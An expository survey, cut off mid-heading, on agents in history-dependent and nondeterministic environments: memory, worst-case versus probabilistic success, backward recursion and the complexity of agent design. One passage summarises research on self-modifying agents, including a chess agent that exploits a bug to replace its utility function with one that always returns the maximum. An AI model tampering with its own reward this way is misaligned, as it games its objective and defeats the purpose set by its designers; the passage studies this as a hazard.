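Wang and Li tested how much worse learners perform when a Markov task becomes history-dependent. They scrambled the states in a way that an agent with memory can undo. A common alternative, hiding part of the state, can remove information the agent needs and so make the task itself harder. In one version, the agent sees the sum of all states so far and can recover the current state by subtracting the previous sum. Repeating the summation n times makes the current state depend on the last n + 1 observations. In another version, the agent sees only the change since the last state. Recovering the current state then takes every observation since the start, although the agent only needs to store their running total. In both versions, the best achievable score is the same as in the original task.

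The experiments applied these changes to two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum). They compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a version whose neural network carries information from one step to the next. The number of repetitions ranged from 0 to 5, with partial versions of the change covering values between 0 and 1. Each combination had three training runs of a million steps.

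Scores generally fell as the dependence on the past became more complex. The learner with memory did better than the one without when the dependence was complex, but it got worse too, even though a perfect solution was still available to it. Having enough memory to hold the right summary evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find it. With only three runs for each combination, and the best checkpoint selected from each run, small differences between the learners mean little.

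Kar and colleagues study an agent that chooses actions using only a small internal state, which it updates from its previous internal state, its last action and the new observation. They prove that this agent can do as well as one that uses the full history if the internal state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next observation. Earlier methods therefore often train the internal state to predict observations. Kar and colleagues instead train the updating of the internal state and the choice of actions together with a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that seems to increase expected reward.

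Kar and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges. After K updates, the average squared size of the gradient is at most of order 1/√K, and for episodes of H steps the bound grows roughly as H^3.5. A gradient near zero means that small changes no longer improve the policy, though a better policy may still exist. They leave convergence to the best policy as an open problem.

The experiments compared the new algorithm with AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, two methods that train the memory to predict. There were five tasks: two mazes in which different places look alike, a medical treatment task with hidden toxicity and resistance, a machine with hidden wear, and a version of CartPole in which the agent sees velocities but not positions. Each method was run ten times per task, for a million steps each time, and evaluated every 10,000 steps. When each run was scored by its best checkpoint, the new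 algorithm had the highest median score in all five tasks. Its learning curves were also better on average, although they fluctuated more in the mazes.

The new algorithm's memory could take only between three and eight values. The competing methods used vectors of three to eight numbers, which can hold much more, so a larger memory doesn't explain the result. In the CartPole task, an agent could in principle reconstruct the exact positions by adding up the velocities, but the memory could take only four values, far too few to store them. The agent still did better than those trained to predict, which fits Hutter's point that acting well can require less information than predicting well. All five tasks, however, are simulations that are Markov when their hidden variables are included in the state, so the results provide little evidence about environments like the prime-numbered door, where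 no finite memory is exact.

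## What it means for an action to have several possible outcomes

Treating the whole history as the state makes any environment Markov but does not remove nondeterminism, because each run still has as many possible continuations as before. When τ(r) has several members, the model allows each of them as the next state but does not specify how one of them comes to occur.

### Where the outcomes come from

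A try at a keypad may have the possible results {outside, inside} for several reasons. The result may depend on chance, as when worn contacts behind the keys make the right code register only half the time. It may depend on a fact the person doesn't know, such as whether the code they remember is right. It may depend on another agent, such as a guard who watches on a camera and chooses whether to release the lock. Or the model may leave out detail. The action *try* doesn't specify which digits the person presses, so even someone who knows the code has two possible outcomes, depending on whether they enter it.

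*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot building an arch out of blocks in a workplace it shares with a person, who can move the blocks after each of the robot's actions. The robot's actions have several possible outcomes only because it doesn't know how the person will react. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) describes nondeterminism more generally as the agent's uncertainty, at the time of planning, about the effects of its actions. This description fits chance, hidden facts and other agents well, but it fits omitted detail less well, because the person who knows the code isn't uncertain about anything.

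The reason the door stayed shut matters when the person tries again. If the door has worn contacts and no alarm, someone who keeps entering the right code will eventually get in. Someone who keeps entering the wrong code never will, and a guard can keep the door shut indefinitely. A history-dependent τ can represent the wrong code, because the set of possible results shrinks to {outside} once those digits have failed. But τ is the same after every run whether the cause is worn contacts or a guard.

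Payne follows Russell and Norvig in calling an environment stochastic when probabilities quantify its nondeterminism. In other nondeterministic environments, outcomes need not have probabilities. Aminof and colleagues write that a modeller might not have probabilities because nobody has measured them, they change over time, or they are hard to estimate, as when a robot runs into an unexpected obstacle.

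### Three standards of success

Recall that an agent may have to succeed on every possible run (the pessimistic standard), on at least one (the optimistic standard, which Wooldridge and Dunne (2000) studied in *Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems*) or with a probability above some number p. (The standards also differ in how hard they are to check, which a later section covers.)

The table applies all three to the keypad with an alarm and a limit of three decisions, where each of the first two tries succeeds with probability 1/2.

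| Agent | Inside on every run | Inside on some run | Probability of getting inside | No alarm on every run | No alarm on some run | Probability of no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never tries | no | no | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| tries once, then waits | no | yes | 1/2 | yes | yes | 1 |
| tries twice, then waits | no | yes | 3/4 | yes | yes | 1 |
| keeps trying | no | yes | 3/4 | no | yes | 3/4 |

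As before, no agent can guarantee getting inside, but one that tries at most twice can guarantee avoiding the alarm. If an agent only has to succeed on some possible run, the only agent that fails at any goal is the one that never tries. Only the probabilities show that two tries are better than one. They also show how high a chance of getting inside we can reasonably demand. For every p below 3/4, some agent gets inside with probability above p, but no agent's probability exceeds 3/4.

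This keypad has finitely many possible runs, each with a positive probability. Success on every run is therefore the same as success with probability 1, and success on some run is the same as success with a probability above 0. When runs can go on forever, success with probability 1 may not mean success on every run. For example, the keypad could have no alarm or limit, and each try could succeed with probability 1/2. An agent that keeps trying would then fail n times in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so it would get in with probability 1. But a run on which every try fails would still be possible.

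Planning researchers call a policy of this kind strong cyclic. It relies on what Aminof and colleagues call stochastic fairness, the assumption that every possible outcome has some non-zero probability, even if nobody knows what it is. In their setting, which has finitely many states and Markov probabilities, whether a policy succeeds with probability 1 depends only on which outcomes are possible. This is no longer true when the probabilities depend on history. Suppose the lock gets stiffer with use, so that the nth try succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1)². Every try may still succeed, but the probability that all of them fail is

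3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · … = 1/2

The possible outcomes are the same as for the lock that opens half the time, but an agent that keeps trying now has only a 50% chance of ever getting in.

A modeller can also state fairness without probabilities, by assuming that if the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Aminof and colleagues report that this assumption and the probabilistic one are interchangeable when the goal is to reach a certain state, but not when the goal concerns the order of events, and that the two have been confused in several published algorithms. In their example, an agent has a single action, which moves it from either end of a row of three places to the middle, and from the middle to either end. A run that repeats left, middle, right, middle forever is fair because both moves from the middle keep occurring. This run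 never achieves the goal of going from the left end to the middle and straight back, but an agent that moves at random from the middle achieves it with probability 1.

### Counting runs is not measuring probability

When there are no probabilities, the proportion of runs that succeed can be a misleading substitute. In an example from Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge, the agent's first action has two possible outcomes, one of which ends the run in failure. After the other, the agent acts three more times, with two possible outcomes each time, so the run can end in 2³ = 8 ways, seven of them successful. Counting the early failure, there are nine possible runs, of which 7/9, or about 78%, succeed.

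Suppose that the possible outcomes of each action are equally likely. The early failure has probability 1/2, and each of the eight other runs has probability 1/2 · 1/8 = 1/16. The probability of success is therefore 7/16, or about 44%. Counting runs overstates this probability because the early failure counts as only one run, even though it happens half the time. The gap grows with the length of the longer branch. If that branch has ten further actions and still only one bad ending, 1,023 of the 1,025 runs succeed, but the probability of success is just under 1/2.

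Counting possible runs can also underestimate the probability of success. The agent that keeps trying the keypad gets inside on two of its three possible runs, or 2/3 of them, but its probability of getting inside is 3/4.

The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states. If *inside* is split into two states, one with the lights on and one with them off, the same agent has five possible runs and gets inside on four, although the door hasn't changed. Assuming that immediate outcomes are equally likely has the same problem. A try now has three possible results, two of them inside, so the probability of getting in would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 with one try and from 3/4 to 8/9 with two. A modeller who needs probabilities has to get them from somewhere other than τ.

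### Trading nondeterminism for ignorance

A modeller can describe any nondeterministic environment as a set of deterministic ones, where the agent is in one of them but doesn't know which. To define one of these environments, the modeller chooses in advance a single state f(r) from τ(r) for every run r that ends in an action and has a possible continuation. In the resulting environment, Env_f, only f(r) can follow r. Env_f is usually history-dependent even if the original was Markov, because f can give different states for two runs that end in the same state and action.

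Each Env_f gives the agent exactly one run, and it is a run that τ allows. In the other direction, take any possible run of the agent in the original environment. Some f returns the states that occur on that run, so the agent has the same run in Env_f. Therefore

R(Ag, Env) = ⋃ R(Ag, Env_f)

where the union is over all functions f. An agent succeeds on every run exactly when it succeeds in every one of the deterministic environments, and it succeeds on some run exactly when it succeeds in at least one of them. De Giacomo and colleagues use this as their definition. Their environment strategies assign a reaction to each sequence of the agent's actions. A strong solution achieves the goal against all the strategies that the model allows, and a cooperative solution achieves it against at least one.

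At the keypad with three decisions, six runs that end in a try have two possible continuations each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 functions f. Many of these differ only after runs that can't occur, for example in what a second try would do after the first has opened the door. Counting such functions as the same environment leaves 30 different environments. Each combines one option from every row of this table, and a third try sets off the alarm in all of them.

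| The person's first try is at | Options |
|---|---|
| the first decision | it opens the door; it fails, but a second try at either later decision opens the door; it fails, and a second try works only at the second decision; it fails, and a second try works only at the third decision; it fails, and so does any second try |
| the second decision | it opens the door; it fails, but a second try opens the door; both fail |
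| the third decision | it opens the door; it fails |

The translation works for stochastic environments too. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) draw all the random numbers in advance and store them in the initial state, hidden from the agent. A state then has the form (s, p₁, p₂, …), where s is the original state and each p is a random number between 0 and 1. Each action uses up the next number. At the keypad, a permitted try would open the door if that number is at most 1/2. Every policy has the same expected reward as before, but the only remaining uncertainty is about the initial state. To search for good policies, Ng and Jordan draw one sample of initial states and test every policy on it, so that no policy looks better merely because it got luckier draws.

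With this method, what happens at the keypad depends only on which of the first three numbers are at most 1/2, so there are eight deterministic environments rather than 30. Three environments would also be enough. In one, the first try opens the door no matter when the agent makes it, in another the second try does, and in the last neither does. The sets of 30, eight and three environments all give every agent the same possible runs and, with suitable probabilities, the same chance of success.

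The sets differ in how two agents would have done in the same environment. Suppose a person tries at the first decision and fails. In the set of three, the try would also have failed if the person had waited first, because a first try that fails at one time fails at any time. In the sets of eight and 30, it might have worked. Neither τ nor μ determines which is right, and Ng and Jordan point out that there are often many ways to let random numbers determine the next state.

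### The difference between chance and ignorance

One objection to the translation is that it represents chance and ignorance in the same way. Someone who doesn't know the code could ask a person who does, but nobody can tell them in advance whether worn contacts will register. A failed attempt at the door whose code is A, B, C or D also makes each remaining code more likely, whereas a failed press of a worn key is no evidence about the next press if each press succeeds or fails independently.

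The translation can even add possibilities that the facts exclude. The door with four possible codes corresponds to four deterministic environments, one for each code. But its τ allows B to succeed when the person enters it first and to fail after A has failed, so under one of the functions f, B opens the door only if the person hasn't tried A, which is impossible with a fixed code. The extra environments leave the agent's possible runs unchanged, so they don't matter if we judge the agent only by those runs, but they do matter if we ask what would have happened if the person had started with B.

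A more careful translation leaves chance alone and moves only the choices without probabilities to the start. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* cites an argument by Rabin and Vardi that any mixture of the two can take this form: one initial nondeterministic move, followed by moves that are random or deterministic. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) follows the same approach and, like earlier work by Halpern and Tuttle, calls a complete set of nondeterministic choices an "adversary". There is then no single probability distribution over runs but a separate one for each adversary. For example, suppose a person doesn't know whether a lock is an old model, on which each of the first two tries works with probability 1/2, or a new one, on which each works with probability 1/4. Two tries succeed with probability 3/4 on the old lock and 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16 on the new one. The person can be sure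 of a probability of at least 7/16 without having any view about which lock it is. (A later section deals with choice when there is a set of probability distributions.)

The initial move must select a complete rule for responding to what happens, not just a fixed sequence of moves. Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024) show why in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, using a fair coin and an adversary who tries to match it. An adversary who chooses before the flip matches the coin with probability 1/2. One who chooses after the flip can match it with any probability from 0 to 1. To move the later choice to the start, the modeller must include four rules: always heads, always tails, copy the coin, and do the opposite. These match the coin with probability 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0 respectively, and choosing randomly between the last two gives every value in between. If the modeller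 included only the first two rules, the adversary would lose the advantage of seeing the coin.

### Should an agent treat nature as an opponent?

The pessimistic standard, which Stewart describes as a game against the environment, has a counterpart in decision theory. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Abraham Wald adapted John von Neumann's work on games to decisions under uncertainty, with nature as the opposing player. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules for playing such games by the axioms they satisfy.

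Planning as if nature were an opponent is useful because a guarantee against every possible outcome requires no probabilities and holds whether the outcomes come from chance, ignorance, another agent or missing detail. Sometimes there is a real opponent, as in the cryptographic protocols that Zilberstein and colleagues mention, where an attacker's probability of guessing a secret must be negligible regardless of the order in which the computers run.

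Still, two examples illustrate the charge that worst-case planning is too pessimistic. De Giacomo and colleagues' robot can't guarantee that it will finish the arch, because the person can always take it apart. A planner that accepts only plans guaranteed to succeed would report that the task is impossible and stop, even if the person doesn't want to interfere. At the keypad, suppose that getting inside is worth 1, staying outside is worth 0, and each try subtracts 0.01 from the payoff. The worst case for two tries is −0.02, so an agent that considers only the worst case never tries. If each try works with probability 1/2, this agent gives up an expected payoff of 0.75 − 0.015 = 0.735 to avoid a possible loss of 0.02.

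De Giacomo and colleagues propose that the agent use a best-effort strategy. One strategy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal in every deterministic environment where the other does, and in at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Such a strategy always exists, and when some strategy can guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes how a best-effort strategy behaves after each history. The strategy guarantees the goal if it can. If it can't, but the goal is still possible, it keeps the goal possible in case the environment cooperates. If the goal is out of reach, it takes any permitted action. The robot would keep building, and if the person's moves ever made it possible to guarantee the arch, the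 robot would guarantee it.

Requiring a best-effort strategy keeps the agent from giving up too soon, but the strategy can still be poor. At the keypad, the requirement rules out both never trying and stopping after one try. It allows waiting twice and then trying once, because in some of the 30 environments only a try at the third decision works. That strategy succeeds with probability 1/2, although another succeeds with probability 3/4. If the modeller knows that timing makes no difference, the set of three environments is the right one, and trying twice then strictly dominates waiting. After two failures the goal is out of reach, so the requirement permits any action, including the try that sets off the alarm, unless avoiding the alarm is also a goal.

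Guarantees also depend on what the modeller counts as possible. Suppose a fault could set off the alarm at any moment, with a probability of one in a billion. If the modeller adds *alarm* to every set of possible outcomes, no agent can guarantee silence, and the standard no longer distinguishes the person who keeps trying from the one who stays away. Leaving the fault out restores the distinction, but the guarantee then doesn't cover faults.

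A model that ignores history can make an achievable goal look impossible to guarantee. In the example of the door with four possible codes and no alarm, if every attempt has the possible results {outside, inside}, whatever has failed before, then an opponent can keep the door shut forever and no agent can guarantee getting in. If τ depends on the history, then once three codes have failed, the only possible result of trying the fourth is inside, so an agent that enters A, B, C and D in turn is certain to get in.

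## Working out what follows an action

A first and a second try at the keypad have the same possible results, *inside* and *outside*, each with probability 1/2. But they aren't worth the same, because the person can safely try again after failing once, while a third try after two failures sets off the alarm. An agent therefore can't value an action by looking only at the states it may lead to.

The value also depends on what the agent will do later. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before (1 for inside, 0 for outside and −3 for the alarm), a first try has failed and two decisions remain. An agent that will try once more and then wait can expect a payoff of 1/2. An agent that will keep trying can expect 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (−3) = −1. The first try was therefore worth 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 to the first agent and 1/2 + 1/2 · (−1) = 0 to the second.

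General reinforcement learning accounts for both history dependence and nondeterminism in its definition of value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the value of a policy π after a history r, V^π(r), as the expected reward from then on if the agent follows π, with later rewards counting for less. The value of an action α after r, usually written Q^π(r, α), is the expected reward if the agent takes α now and follows π afterwards.

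### Working backwards from the end

When every run ends after a limited number of actions, the agent can find the best policy by starting from the finished runs. The value V(r) of a finished run is its payoff. For an unfinished run that ends in a state,

V(r) = max Q(r, α)

where the maximum is over the actions α that have at least one possible next state. Q(r, α) combines the values of the runs r –α→ e, for every e in τ(r –α→), and the standard of success determines how:

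- if every run must succeed, Q(r, α) is the minimum of these values;
- if one possible run is enough, it is the maximum;
- if probabilities count, it is the expected value, Σ μ(e | r –α→) · V(r –α→ e).

Let the payoff be 1 for success and 0 for failure. With the minimum, V(e₀) = 1 means that some agent can guarantee success. With the expected value, V(e₀) is the highest probability of success that any agent can achieve.

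*Learning Depth-First Search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2006) uses one such equation for deterministic problems, nondeterministic problems, Markov decision processes and games, changing only how it combines the outcomes of an action. The paper counts costs instead of payoffs, so the agent minimizes cost and the worst outcome is the one with the maximum cost. Its states are not histories, but the equation also works for histories because any environment is Markov once its states are histories.

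The keypad with three decisions has seven unfinished runs, all of which end with the person outside. The table gives their values with expected payoffs, starting from the last decision.

| Actions so far | Value of *try* | Value of *wait* | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| try, try | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| try, wait | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| wait, try | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| wait, wait | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| try | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
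| wait | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| none | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The value of the state *outside* ranges from 0 to 3/4, depending on how the person got there. The best policies try twice and wait once, and the wait can come at any of the three decisions. If the agent used the minimum instead, every unfinished run would be worth 0, and the calculation would rule out only the third try.

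A run that never ends has no last decision to work backward from, so Leike uses discounting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step of delay multiplies them by γ, and values are divided by the largest possible total, then ignoring everything after the next n steps changes a value by at most γⁿ. For γ = 0.9, looking 44 steps ahead gives a value within 0.01 of the true one. With three states and two actions, 44 steps can unfold in up to 6⁴⁴ ways, which is more than 10³⁴. The recursion defines the best action, but for most environments it would take too much computation to carry out in full.

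Discounting also ensures that a best policy exists, provided that rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. Without discounting, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/n if it stops at step n, and nothing if it never stops. Stopping one step later always gives a larger reward, so for every policy there is a better one.

Bonet and Geffner show that an agent can often skip much of the tree. The agent starts with estimates for states that are never too pessimistic and follows the policy that looks best by those estimates. Whenever this policy can reach a state whose estimate doesn't fit those of the states after it, the agent corrects the estimate. Once no such state is left, the policy is optimal, even if the estimates for states it never reaches are still wrong.

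### A plan for every contingency

In a deterministic environment a policy has only one run, so the agent could list its actions in advance and carry them out without observing the results. A list isn't generally enough in a nondeterministic environment, because the best next action can depend on which outcome has occurred. For example, the solution to a mate-in-two chess problem is a first move together with a mating reply to every defence. Bonet and Geffner likewise distinguish deterministic models, where solutions are sequences of actions, from games, where they are trees.

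A plan that specifies an action for each possible sequence of earlier outcomes can be far longer than a fixed list of actions. For ten actions in a row, each with two possible outcomes, the list has ten entries, while the plan may need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

A player can guarantee more if it doesn't have to name its targets in advance. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a player tries to visit several targets while an opponent makes some of the moves. In one example, the player can guarantee visiting two of the five targets, but the opponent decides which two. If the player has to name the targets in advance, it can guarantee only one.

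The plan only has to cover histories that the agent's earlier choices leave open. "Try twice, then wait" has to specify an action at the start, after one failure and after two, but not for the other four unfinished runs. Leike notes that a policy with the best possible value at the start also takes a best action after every history it can reach.

A policy that is nearly optimal at the start may fall far short of the best value later. An agent that always tries the keypad falls short by 3/4 at the start. After two failures it falls short by 3, because its next action is certain to set off the alarm. The shortfall at the start is smaller because two failures happen only a quarter of the time. In general, a policy that falls short by ε at the start can fall short by ε/p after a history that has probability p.

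### Predicting one's own later choices

The recursion takes the maximum at every later decision, which assumes that the agent will choose well each time. On that assumption, trying first and waiting first at the keypad are both worth 3/4. Now suppose the person knows that a failed try will annoy them into pressing keys until the episode ends. Trying first is then worth 0. Waiting first is still worth 3/4, because only two decisions remain and two tries can't set off the alarm. This person should wait first, although waiting only uses up a decision.

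Ulysses has a similar problem in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he predicts that their song will make him want to stay on their island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses the story to compare approaches to a series of choices. A naive agent assumes that it can follow any path through the decision tree, so a naive Ulysses sails to the island untied, meaning to continue home, and never leaves. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose at each later point and picks the best action given those predictions. A sophisticated Ulysses therefore has himself tied to the mast, which is somewhat humiliating, and gets home.

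Some philosophers defend resolute choice, in which the agent, under suitable conditions, sticks to the plan it first judged best. The encyclopedia objects that choosing against one's preferences to carry out an old plan seems to contradict the notion of a preference. If the agent cares about keeping commitments, the payoffs should already include that. I would not add a payoff for keeping commitments for the person at the keypad, and none is needed. When payoffs and probabilities stay fixed and the agent maximizes expected payoff, the plan that was best at the start is still best after every history that the plan can reach, so resolute and sophisticated agents do equally well.

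 (Uncertainty without probabilities can reverse plans even so, as a later section shows.)

The same question arises for AI systems that can rewrite their own programs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action also selects its policy for the next step. The agent can predict its future "ignorantly", by assuming that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even after it has been replaced, or "realistically", by using the replacement policy. An agent that predicts ignorantly sees no harm in adopting a policy that will act badly, just as a naive Ulysses sees no harm in staying untied.

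An agent that can change its goals needs more than realistic prediction. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, which measures how well it is doing, with one that always returns the maximum. If the agent judged the future by the new function, it would rate the change a complete success. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in their model, because a learning agent follows a single function from histories to actions throughout, even as it comes to respond differently to the same state.

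### Agents that remember less

The recursion may give a different action for every history, and few agents could store them all. Laurence and colleagues therefore study agents with less to go on. Besides reactive agents, they define k-reactive agents, whose action depends only on the last k states and the actions between them, and oblivious agents, whose action depends only on how many actions they have taken so far. A timer that turns the heating on at six every morning is oblivious. For n states and a actions, their programs need at most about this much space:

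| Agent | Size of the program in bits |
|---|---|
| reactive | n · log₂ a |
| k-reactive | (n · a)ᵏ · log₂ a |
| oblivious, taking m actions | m · log₂ a |

At the keypad, a reactive agent has to do the same thing whenever it is outside. Always waiting and always trying both have an expected payoff of 0. Trying twice and then waiting, which requires memory, has an expected payoff of 3/4.

An agent without memory can recover part of the difference by acting at random. If it tries with probability p at each decision, its expected payoff is

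3p/2 − 3p²/4 − 3p³/4

which reaches a maximum of about 0.47 when p is about 0.55. Ryabko and Hutter's point that some deterministic policy always achieves the highest value holds for agents that can use the whole history, but not for agents restricted to the current state.

An agent at the keypad doesn't need a full record either. An oblivious agent that tries, tries and waits earns 3/4, because if it is still outside after two decisions, both tries must have failed. A 2-reactive agent can earn as much by trying at the start, waiting after a try and trying after a wait. Without the limit of three decisions, that agent would eventually make a third try. A 3-reactive agent could avoid this by trying only while its run contains fewer than three states.

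Laurence and colleagues warn that a search restricted to reactive agents may miss a solution even when some agent can guarantee success. Suppose a lock with two buttons opens when left and then right are pressed, and its only states are *closed* and *open*. A reactive agent presses the same button forever, but an oblivious agent that presses left and then right always opens it.

### When the current state is enough

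An agent doesn't need memory to reach a state in G without ever entering a state in B if the environment is Markov and every run ends after a limited number of actions. Under these conditions, if any agent can guarantee success, some reactive agent can too.

The proof works backwards. Call a state safe if an agent that starts there can guarantee never entering B, and winning if it can guarantee reaching G as well. Because the environment is Markov, neither property depends on how the agent got to the state. The reactive agent follows this rule:

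- in a winning state outside G, take an action that leads only to winning states;
- in any other safe state, take an action that leads only to safe states, unless the run is over.

An agent that starts in a winning state stays in winning states until it reaches G. It must reach G because the run has to end, and the run can end in a winning state only if that state is in G. From then on the agent stays in safe states, so it never enters B.

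The same state may occur in a run that has already reached G and in one that hasn't. The rule treats both runs as if they still needed to reach G. This is harmless because every winning state is also safe.

This works even if runs have no length limit. Bose and colleagues describe the corresponding method for a single set of targets in a finite game where positions can repeat. It ranks each position by the number of steps within which the player can force a visit to a target. The player always moves to a position of lower rank, so the move depends only on the current position.

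The result depends on requiring guaranteed success. Suppose a quiz show contestant has a 1/2 chance of winning a prize on the first question. Whatever happens, the contestant may then stop or take a second question, with a 1/2 chance of winning a prize and a 1/2 chance of being disqualified. The goal is to win at least one prize and never be disqualified. A contestant who stops after winning a prize and otherwise continues succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. If the state when the contestant makes this choice doesn't record the first result, a reactive contestant succeeds with probability only 1/2, whether they always stop or always continue.

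### Tasks that require memory

The proof also fails when the agent has two goals. Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge give an example in which the environment is history-independent, but the right action in state e₃ still depends on whether the run passed through e₁ or e₂.

The tourist who wants to see both the cathedral and the museum can face a problem of this form. Suppose a bus driver chooses to stop at one of the two and then drives to the main square, where the tourist has time for one more visit. The environment is still Markov, but the tourist must now go to the other sight. A reactive tourist always makes the same choice at the square, and so misses one of the sights on one of the two possible runs. An oblivious tourist does no better, because both runs are equally long. The tourist needs memory only because of the task, whereas the person at the keypad needs it because of how the environment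 responds.

Remembering the last stop is enough here, so a 2-reactive tourist would succeed. If the tourist first stays in the square for a while, and the model divides that time into steps, the last k states may all be the square. The tourist still needs to remember only one fact, but no fixed k is large enough for every length of stay.

The memory a player needs can grow quickly with the number of goals. Bose and colleagues prove that a player who can guarantee visiting k sets of targets never needs more than 2ᵏ − 1 memory states. The player can use one state for each collection of sets visited so far, except the complete collection, since the player has then already won. For k = 1, this is a single state, which is equivalent to having no memory.

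They also describe a game that needs all 2ᵏ − 1 memory states. In every round the opponent names one of k goals. The player can achieve that goal and continue to another round, or achieve all the others and end the game. The player wins by achieving each goal the first time the opponent names it, and ending the game as soon as the opponent repeats one. To do this, the player must remember exactly which goals have been named. With ten goals there are 1,023 memory states, although ten yes-or-no entries are enough to store them.

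Some facts about the past affect success but aren't worth remembering. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Two runs that end at the same spot can earn different rewards if the robot stepped on a decoration in one of them. The robot must remember whether it has collected the coffee, since this determines where to go next. But it gains nothing by remembering that it broke a decoration, because it can no longer succeed.

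A designer can supply the missing memory with a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks the agent's progress through the task and issues the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this turns a history-dependent reward into a Markov one, so standard learning algorithms apply again. In that paper's mining example, the agent earns 1 for bringing gold to the market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, and the machine records which metal the agent has collected. The tourist's machine would record which sights the tourist has seen. Bose and colleagues use the same idea in their proof by adding the collection of visited sets to the state, which leaves a single goal that a player can pursue without further memory.

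The designer of a task knows what counts as progress and can usually write such a machine. Supplying the memory that the environment requires is harder, because the designer may not know which past actions matter.

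## How hard it is to tell whether any agent can succeed

A designer who knows exactly how an environment responds may still be unable to tell whether any agent can do a given task in it. Wooldridge posed this as the general problem of agent design in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems* (2000): given an environment and a task, is there an agent that accomplishes the task on every possible run? At the keypad door with three decisions, no agent can get inside on every run, but there is one that always avoids the alarm.

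Backward recursion can determine whether any agent can succeed in an environment as small as this one. Complexity theory studies how fast the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. To measure the size of a history-dependent environment, researchers need a way to write down τ, and a full table would have an entry for every run that ends in an action. They therefore describe τ by a program that takes such a run and computes the possible next states. The length of the program counts towards the size of the problem. The program must also run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the run.

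Stewart repaired two details of this set-up. No general method can check that a program runs in polynomial time, so Stewart attaches a clock that stops the program after nᵏ + k steps on an input of length n, for a stated k. Stewart also changed the limit on the number of actions. Earlier work required every run to end after a number of actions polynomial in the product of the number of states and the number of available actions. Stewart objects that this makes no sense, presumably because a polynomial describes growth across many environments, whereas in a single environment any finite number is below some polynomial. Stewart instead supplies the limit as a number b with the environment and adds b to the size of the problem. The earlier proofs essentially still hold after this change.

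### The main results

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes. These are the ones that matter here:

- NL: a computer can confirm a yes answer by reading a solution once from start to end, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.
- P: a computer can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
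- co-NP: every no answer has such a proof.
- PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

NL lies inside P, P lies inside both NP and co-NP, and all of them lie inside PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates easily into it, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, and no program solves one correctly every time. Some are semi-decidable, meaning that a program can eventually confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

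| Environment | Nondeterministic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| history-dependent, limited number of actions | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Markov, limited number of actions | P-complete | NL-complete |
| history-dependent, no limit, achievement task | undecidable but semi-decidable | undecidable but semi-decidable |
| history-dependent, no limit, maintenance task | not even semi-decidable | not even semi-decidable |

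With a limit on the number of actions, achievement and maintenance tasks are equally hard.

The Markov row is easy because backward recursion needs only one value for each combination of a state and a number of actions left. Ten states and a limit of 50 actions give 500 values. In a deterministic environment, an achievement task amounts to finding a route on a map of one-way streets, which is the standard NL-complete problem. (This assumes that τ is listed as a table. If τ is a program, merely running it can be as hard as any problem in P.)

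In a nondeterministic environment, the route must work even though an opponent chooses the turn at some junctions. Finding the output of a logic circuit, a standard P-complete problem, has the same form. Suppose the circuit contains only OR gates, which are on if at least one input is on, and AND gates, which are on if all their inputs are. The agent and the opponent trace a path back from the output, with the agent choosing the wire at each OR gate and the opponent choosing it at each AND gate. The circuit's output is on exactly when the agent can guarantee that the path ends at a circuit input that is on.

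### Environments that check a formula

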